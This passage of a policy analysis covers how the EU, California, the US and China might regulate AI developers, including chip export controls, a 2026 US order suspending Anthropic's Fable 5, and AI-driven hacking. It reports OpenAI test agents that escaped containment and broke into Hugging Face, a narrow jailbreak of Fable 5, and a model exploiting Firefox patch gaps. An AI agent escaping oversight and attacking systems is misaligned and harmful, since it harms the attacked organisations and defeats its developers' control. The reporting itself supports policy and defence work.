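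The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received one, mainly companies that had not been in informal contact with the office. Chinese developers could easily fit that description, but none has been publicly identified as a recipient, and no order against a Chinese open-weight model is publicly known. Most of the publicly known activity concerns American companies. OpenAI filed an incident report, and by September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

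In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice". Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times report that the Commission's AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. Open-weight models should at least be easy to test, since the office can download them without asking the developer.

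Penalties are harder to enforce. A company with turnover below €500 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, which could be severe for a small developer. But courts in one country rarely collect fines for another, so the EU would need the company to have customers or property in Europe. A recall order would also have limited effect, because it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

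European demand for Chinese models gives the EU some leverage over developers that want paying customers there. *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into its product-management software and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% after moving to DeepSeek-V3. It also reports that none of the big Chinese model developers had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had joined. (This is a different code from the one on general-purpose models that Meta refused to sign.) Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and could lose that business, but a developer that only publishes weights has no European sales to lose.

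### Could California enforce SB 53 abroad?

SB 53 doesn't exclude foreign companies, but California's attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty. An American court can hear such a case only if the company has enough ties to the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would probably be enough, while publishing model weights that some Californians download is a much weaker tie. If the state won, it could try to collect from the company's property in the United States, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce the penalty.

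The US Constitution also limits how far a state's laws can reach. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, because the law conflicted with federal policy. SB 53 is less vulnerable to such a challenge because it treats American and foreign developers alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the court allowed California to set standards for pork sold in the state even though farmers raised most of the pigs elsewhere.

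No public case has tested SB 53 against a foreign developer, and there may not be one soon, because no Chinese model with a usable compute estimate reaches the law's threshold. Alibaba is the most likely first target because its revenue is high enough for civil penalties and it does business in the United States. An American cloud company that only hosts a Chinese model isn't the model's developer, so California can't use SB 53 against it.

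### Chips

Export controls are the main way the United States can affect how Chinese developers train their models. The Commerce Department requires a licence to send advanced chips to China and can refuse to grant one. The controls also cover many chips made in other countries with American technology. The government can therefore put pressure on a few suppliers, above all Nvidia, even though it has no power over the developers.

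Washington allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips, which are less powerful than its newer Blackwell generation, to China case by case. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia has stopped selling even the licensed H200s there, though it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. Beijing had discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the H200 to support domestic chipmakers, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

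Analysts disagree about whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the controls a cautionary tale, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. They also say Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. But the gap could have narrowed faster without the controls, and popularity on OpenRouter partly reflects price.

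Differences in training compute are better evidence that chips matter. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro was trained with about a fiftieth of the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, which came out nine months earlier, though the figure for Grok 4 is speculative. A chip shortage could plausibly explain so large a gap, but DeepSeek also trains unusually efficiently and has a smaller budget. Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

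Some chips get through anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers take computers containing its chips into China. Three bills aim to close gaps in the controls:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips. It also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.
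- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

None of the three measures was law by early December. Lawmakers had moved in July to add them all to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, which Politico called a significant endorsement (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but Nvidia helped get a similar measure removed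 from last year's bill.

The chip industry disagrees in public about whether tracking would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a claim by Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, that Nvidia's staff told him they could track the chips. The company put nothing in writing, and its trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The strictest option in the draft would make chips respond to location checks.

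One way to do this is to time a chip's answer to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's distance d from the server and the round-trip time t must satisfy

d ≤ 200 × t / 2

with d in kilometres and t in milliseconds. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method would fail if smugglers extracted the chip's secret key and let another machine answer for it.

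### Rented computing

Even perfect location tracking wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from renting chips in a Malaysian or Norwegian data centre, because the chips would be where they should be. For years this was a large gap in the law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access.

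The American controls on overseas chip access that began on November 19 are too recent to show results. Nvidia announced at the end of November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, whose records American officials could audit. A data-centre operator can check who pays the bill, but a shell company may hide the real customer. The rules also give the American government no obvious way to control a foreign data centre that uses only Chinese chips.

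### Export controls on models

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that extended export controls to the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published weights. In May the Trump administration, which never enforced the rule, announced that it was rescinding it. In any case, an American export rule could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing a model it had trained in China.

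The exemption followed from how export law treats public information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations do not cover widely disseminated software, an exception that reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information. A government could try to stop a domestic developer from publishing a model, but restricting access after publication is much harder.

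On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic announced Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed the first export control on access to a particular AI model. Its letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected cyber defenders. The requirement applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

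The government feared that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, in which a user asks the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. With hundreds of millions of users, Anthropic had reason to play the problem down, but if it was right, the shutdown removed little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

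A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, but Fable 5 stayed offline. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the administration's request, although it faced no comparable order.

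The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal officials test future frontier models before release and agreed to work with other companies on a shared scale for jailbreak severity.

### Was the order legal?

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. It relied partly on a power to restrict exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export of the model. The law firm Mayer Brown calls both steps unprecedented and says the pending Remote Access Security Act suggests Congress thought BIS lacked this authority.

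Under the export regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export to that person's country, but only if it amounts to a "release" of the technology. Someone who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights. The government might reply that an answer releases part of the model because a rival can use it for distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as such an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct its source code.

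Lawyers have also suggested that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology, for example if it contains instructions for making a controlled item. But the letter covered every use of the two models, including harmless ones, and did not say which controlled items their answers could help someone make. The withdrawal leaves the main question unsettled, so a future administration could try the same approach.

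### The turn to alternatives

The order worked on Anthropic immediately because the company could switch its models off. The government had no such option with Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the next day and advertised access without borders. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls.

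Graylin and Rosenwasser present all three as responses to the order. The marketing did use the order, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes a long time to train and would have been released soon anyway. Huxiu cites a Financial Times report that the shutdown made a deep impression on European companies, and French President Emmanuel Macron complained about it at the G7 summit. Price was another reason to switch, as Floxy's savings suggest. It is hard to tell how many customers left American models because of the order and how many were already leaving.

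Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that such orders lock most of the leading laboratories' engineers out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover. Even so, a company can lose important staff to a ban that covers only a minority of its engineers.

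### Hosting sites, clouds and business users

American officials have considered restricting Chinese models in the United States. After the White House accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Lawfare also mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

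Sanctions on a developer could forbid Americans from doing business with it. American cloud providers might have to stop selling its models, and Hugging Face, which is based in New York, might have to remove them. But the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions protects trade in "informational materials", such as books and films, and lawyers could argue that a published weight file counts as informational material. A 2019 executive order might be a better legal basis, since its purpose was to restrict foreign technology coming into the country.

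A hosting ban would inconvenience ordinary users most, since someone determined to get GLM-5.3 could still download it from a Chinese site or a file-sharing network and run it on a rented server. Large cloud providers could instead keep offering the model with their own filters and customer checks, so businesses don't lose access. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes most export controls, says the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act. Tech Policy Press also rejects bans on open models but argues that the developers of these models should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

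Governments can also put duties on businesses that use Chinese models, for example through purchasing rules or bank supervision. But companies may not know which model they are using. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports that regulators worry about businesses unwittingly relying on Chinese AI through "open-source" software. Developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the original may be hard to recognise. Rules for businesses can protect their customers and data, but they don't constrain criminals who download the same models.

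### Where export controls can still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips and chipmaking machines look like the best chokepoints because few companies make them and they can't be downloaded. Rented computing is a weaker chokepoint because operators have to know who their customers are. Closed models are also a chokepoint, but controls on them affect only their developers.

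The opposing view is that chokepoints no longer decide who leads in AI. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concedes that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays, but argues that innovation now spreads through open models and developers in many countries. It reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. In this view, if Washington stopped American companies from publishing weights, the rest of the world would build on Chinese models.

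These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different aims. Downloads matter for commercial influence and technical standards, and chip controls may well fail to preserve American leadership in either. Someone worried about the safety of followers' models cares more about when the next dangerous capability can be downloaded. A control that delayed it by three months could be useful even if every startup used Qwen. But the control would have to work before training finished, and most of the chips for the next few Chinese models may already be in place.

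## Would China restrict its own developers?

The Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, which no foreign government can do. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had done so. It strictly regulates AI services for people in China. In October it also proposed export controls on some model weights, but most open-weight releases could continue under them.

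### What Chinese law already requires

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They cover companies that offer generated text, images and other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures ban content that undermines state power or national unity and hold companies responsible for what their models produce. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

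A 2024 technical standard required a developer to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The developer also needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse 95% of those in a sample. Most of the 31 risks concerned political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing.

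Catastrophic misuse received much less attention. The standard directed developers to watch for models that could help people write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, or that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no pass mark for any of these. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses such dangers at more length but is only guidance. California's SB 53, by contrast, regulates how developers handle catastrophic risk and does not cover ordinary content. Chinese developers are therefore substantially regulated, but few of their binding duties concern the harms that frontier safety laws address.

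The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a company that only uploaded weights to a foreign site would probably fall outside them. But most large developers also run a chatbot in China, which they have to register. The government has other ways to control what people in China can use, and it has restricted access to Hugging Face, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline of Chinese policy. None of these controls protects people abroad from misuse of a downloaded model.

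### Why companies publish weights and the state lets them

Chinese companies publish weights partly because foreign customers don't trust them with their data. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning access through the company's own servers. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), he also said that Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024 and that DeepSeek's success with R1 changed the leadership's mind. The Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2026) explains that companies hope to win users first and then sell them cloud and support services. Publishing weights also lets customers run a model on their own chips, which helps a company that has too few chips to serve everyone.

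The shortage of chips also gives the state a reason to approve of Chinese companies publishing their models, because developers around the world then improve them at their own expense. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. That is much longer than the lags researchers measured on tests in 2026, perhaps because Chinese developers get more out of each chip. Liang may also have overstated the gap, since he was speaking to investors who might pay for more chips. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion.

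Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their hardware to a model when they have its weights. Liang estimated that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese laboratories had adapted to scarce computing but that the workarounds took up engineering time, according to the Asia Society Policy Institute's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

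Beijing also wants influence over technical standards. At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China promises to help developing countries use AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang cite, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. Open-weight models also benefit Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces, which can run them offline on secret data without depending on a supplier.

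### Why China might stop

The most obvious reason for China to restrict its developers is that criminals or foreign spies could use a Chinese model to attack Chinese networks. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that this danger was small, because few people have enough hardware to run the largest models on a threatening scale, and the United States, which has the hardware, already has better models. Z.ai has an obvious interest in this view. But criminals can rent servers, and an attacker may need only a few copies of a model to damage a poorly defended network.

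Officials also want to keep valuable technology in China. In July the Commerce Ministry was asking companies how to stop Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. This concern grows as Chinese models improve, because publishing a leading model also gives it to American competitors.

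Even without government restrictions, Chinese companies may stop releasing model weights to make more money. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without releasing the weights. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted more revenue from paid access. If releasing weights mainly helps a company become known, companies that are already well known gain less from it.

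Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, considers political dissent a less likely reason for restrictions. He points out that people in China must verify their identity to use the large online platforms, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used a model to organise opposition.

### The signs before October

Chinese scholars had been proposing limits for some time. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

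- Developers of basic, general-purpose models would only file information with a regulator.
- Developers of frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Developers of models that bear on national security would, in principle, keep the weights private.

Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws. Taken literally, the ban would rule out many good coding models as well as GLM-5.3.

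On July 7 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the restrictions might cover both closed and open-weight models, and that officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) connects the talks to worries about hacking and to the American order that had taken Anthropic's models offline in June. On July 8 Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego said in Shen's *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (2026) that China might conclude, like the United States, that such models are too dangerous to release, "especially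 in open form".

On July 17, President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster reads the speech as a sign that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster therefore disagrees with some observers who took the remark about open source as a promise that open releases would continue.

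Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights ten days after the speech, and Z.ai later published GLM-5.3. Webster wrote that hacking risks might eventually persuade Beijing to act, but that the best Chinese models were then well behind American ones. That gap became a weaker explanation for Beijing's inaction after GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits in Anthropic's tests. Officials either accepted the risk or were not yet ready to act.

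### The October export controls

On October 16 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. The government would ban exports of some, including technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and require a licence for others, including AI-assisted discovery of security flaws. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would also cover core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

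The draft covers the weights and source code of large models above a performance threshold, but leaves that threshold to the final version. *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* (Saillofest, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the threshold would be either 2 trillion parameters or a world top-ten ranking in performance and security tests. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would qualify on size alone. A smaller model such as GLM-5.3 might qualify through its test results, so the ranking criterion could cover followers that fall below the American and European compute thresholds.

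However, the controls depend on how a model reaches foreign users. The table is based on explanations China's Ministry of Commerce gave when it published the draft, including its answer about running models overseas.

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | No export control |
| In a lightweight version on a user's device | No export control |
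| A restricted model on the developer's own overseas cloud | Automatic licence possible |
| A restricted model on other overseas servers | Counts as an export and normally needs a licence |
| Through a new open-source release | Automatic licence, in effect cleared on filing |
| Technology already public | No export control |

The draft would do little to restrict open-weight models because it grants open-source releases an automatic licence. A model could still fall under the ban on malicious-code technology if officials apply it to general-purpose models that can write exploits. GLM-5.3 can find and exploit flaws, so it is unclear whether its successor would get an automatic licence, need an ordinary one or be banned.

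Public consultation ended on November 15, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (财联社, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by October 23, and that MiniMax's registration covered some upcoming models as well as recent ones. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV as saying that AI companies could continue their business "as usual". On November 4, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the best open-weight model in the world.

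Registration has not visibly slowed followers so far. But it lets the government learn about some models before their release and gives officials an obvious point at which to refuse one.

### Talks with the United States

China and the United States have started to discuss AI accidents, but not limits on development. In September 2026, the month Trump and Xi held a summit, the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

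An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an experimental American model broke into a Chinese company's network, as an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's, Washington could quickly explain that the breach was not a state attack. But the channel would not impose any duty on developers.

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that Trump had refused to cooperate much further with China, despite the progress at the summit. Two weeks later, China's Commerce Ministry said it wanted to work with other countries to prevent loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI technology. But on October 21, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China objected to American sanctions.

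### What an agreement would need

An agreement that covered followers would need a shared threshold, a way to check compliance, and a rule on publishing weights. Amodei's plan to slow the frontier ends with verified coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments but contains no treaty text.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a detailed draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10^23 FLOP. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a registered facility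 that inspectors could monitor.

These limits would easily cover the followers. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each used about three times the compute the draft allows, and even the Swiss model Apertus used six times the allowed amount. The small models trained for *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered data, would need monitoring.

But low limits are harder to verify than high ones. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, so one chip manages about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The number of chips needed to complete a training run of C FLOP in a year is therefore

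n = C / (1.3 × 10^22).

A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 80 chips. A run at the American threshold of 10^26 would need about 8,000 chips, which would draw roughly 11 megawatts with cooling and be much harder to hide. By the same arithmetic, an unregistered group of 16 chips would take about five years to reach MIRI's limit. Inspectors would have to track nearly every advanced chip, including smuggled ones and those made in China. MIRI proposes monitoring chip factories, inspecting data centres, protecting whistleblowers and using each country's intelligence services to do this.

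Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit, just as they weaken the current thresholds. If compute needs fell threefold each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would need less than 10^24 after about 4.2 years. MIRI's draft therefore bans some AI research, including work on more efficient training. This ban may be the most intrusive part of the draft and the hardest to enforce. Barnett's catalogue suggests that about half of the published advances behind two leading models would have been possible with eight H100s, and registration would be required only at 16.

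A training limit also doesn't affect models people have already downloaded. For future models, both countries could agree to test them before publication and withhold the weights of any that cross an agreed line, perhaps starting from Chen's three tiers. This rule would need fewer inspectors than a training limit, because everyone can see when a company publishes a model. But nobody could undo a violation, and a government might blame it on a leak. China would also give up more than the United States, since its developers publish most of the capable open-weight models, and it might want access to American chips in return.

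Limits on training would set the United States back more than China. If China really has 5% of America's computing power, a ceiling that both countries could easily reach would remove most of America's twentyfold advantage in training. Beijing might find that attractive, particularly if Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, was right in telling Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Washington would probably resist losing that advantage, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its treaty does not yet exist.

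## What do rules on leaders achieve if followers escape them?

Rules on leaders can reduce dangers that only the leaders' models pose. They can also give everyone else a few months' warning of what open-weight models will be able to do, but the warning helps only if people act on it in time. In 2026, AI models found software flaws much faster than programmers repaired them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

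In July 2026 two AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that the agents had been on the internet for more than four days before the attack. The attack ran from July 9 to July 13 and involved more than 17,600 hacking actions.

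The intruder reached some internal datasets and login credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days after Hugging Face published its disclosure, OpenAI said its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

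This incident is a good argument for regulating leaders, but not for the particular duties they have now. It would have happened even if every Chinese and open-weight developer had been perfectly careful, while better containment at one leading company could have prevented it. A rule that made a handful of companies monitor their test agents and warn victims at once might also have spared Hugging Face days of investigating an unknown attacker. But the existing rules didn't prevent the break-in or require anyone to disclose it, even though California's SB 53 had been in force for six months.

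AI-driven AI research also begins with the leaders, and getting far with it takes a great deal of compute. When a developer uses its best model to design the next one, the risk arises inside the company, before it releases anything. Rules about how people use published models can't address that risk, so governments have to regulate the developer.

### Does the danger return with the followers?

Some of these dangers will return when followers reach the same level. Open-weight models trailed the leading models by roughly four to seven months on hacking tests, so agents comparable to the July ones could be available for download by early 2027. Many more organisations could then make the same mistake. Suppose three leaders each have a 5% chance of such an accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. If 1,000 organisations later run similar agents, each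 with a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

Each later accident should do less harm, though, if defenders have stronger models by then and the leaders have published what they learned about containing agents. So a rule on leaders can delay such accidents and make them less harmful, even if it can't prevent them permanently.

Automated research could widen or narrow the gap between leaders and followers. If each generation of models greatly speeds up work on the next, developers with little compute may fall further behind, and rules on the leaders would cover the greatest danger for longer. But if the important step turns out to be a method that needs little compute and that others can copy, followers could start the same process after a short delay.

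### Early warning from the leaders' models

Tests of a leader's model show what followers will probably be able to do some months later. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks, work that would take human professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. It completed the second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done even once.

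Ho combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On the old trend, the leading developers would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November, but Z.ai published the comparable GLM-5.3 in August. Someone who planned by the trend alone would have prepared too late, although the wide interval makes this uncertain.

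Ho was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. The number of serious vulnerabilities on record across 21 large organisations exceeded its 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

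No law made Anthropic restrict the model. On May 22 the company wrote that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models. Eighteen days later it announced Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. The safeguards may have improved that quickly, but outsiders had no say in the decision. A rule could require independent testers to agree before a release, and it would also apply to a leader less willing to wait.

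### What Project Glasswing repaired

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7 with about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), most partners each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within a month. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives some of the credit to other AI models.

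Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, fared worse. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects itself and had found 23,019 possible flaws by May 22. Human experts checked 1,752 that the model had rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

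The table shows how the scan progressed. The May figure for fixes appears in a message archived by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, and the later figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Known fixes | Fixes as a share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
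| September 8 | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

These percentages make the programme look worse than it was. Anthropic's public ledger evidently leaves out repairs that partners made to their own software, since Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the November total. Anthropic also learns of some open-source repairs late or not at all. In addition, most of the findings hadn't reached a maintainer. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) counts 4,866 findings reported but not yet fixed. Adding the 217 fixes makes 5,083 reports, of which maintainers had fixed about 4%.

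Even so, 15 additional fixes in eight weeks is a poor result. Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand and that human checking was the bottleneck. It then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves much of the work to them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor and had nine still to assess. Curl is one of the most thoroughly audited programs, so its rejection rate may not be typical.

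VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or may have been fixed before attackers could use them. Schneier (2026) had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Requiring developers to report on such programmes in a standard form would make the programmes easier to judge.

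Companies that repair their own code work much faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. The comparison suggests that many defenders needed programmers and money more than early access to a restricted model.

### How fast do repairs have to be?

A security fix can help an attacker, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. The period between publishing a fix and delivering it to users is called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 used this gap to attack Firefox.

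The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as it loaded, and the attack worked against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it.

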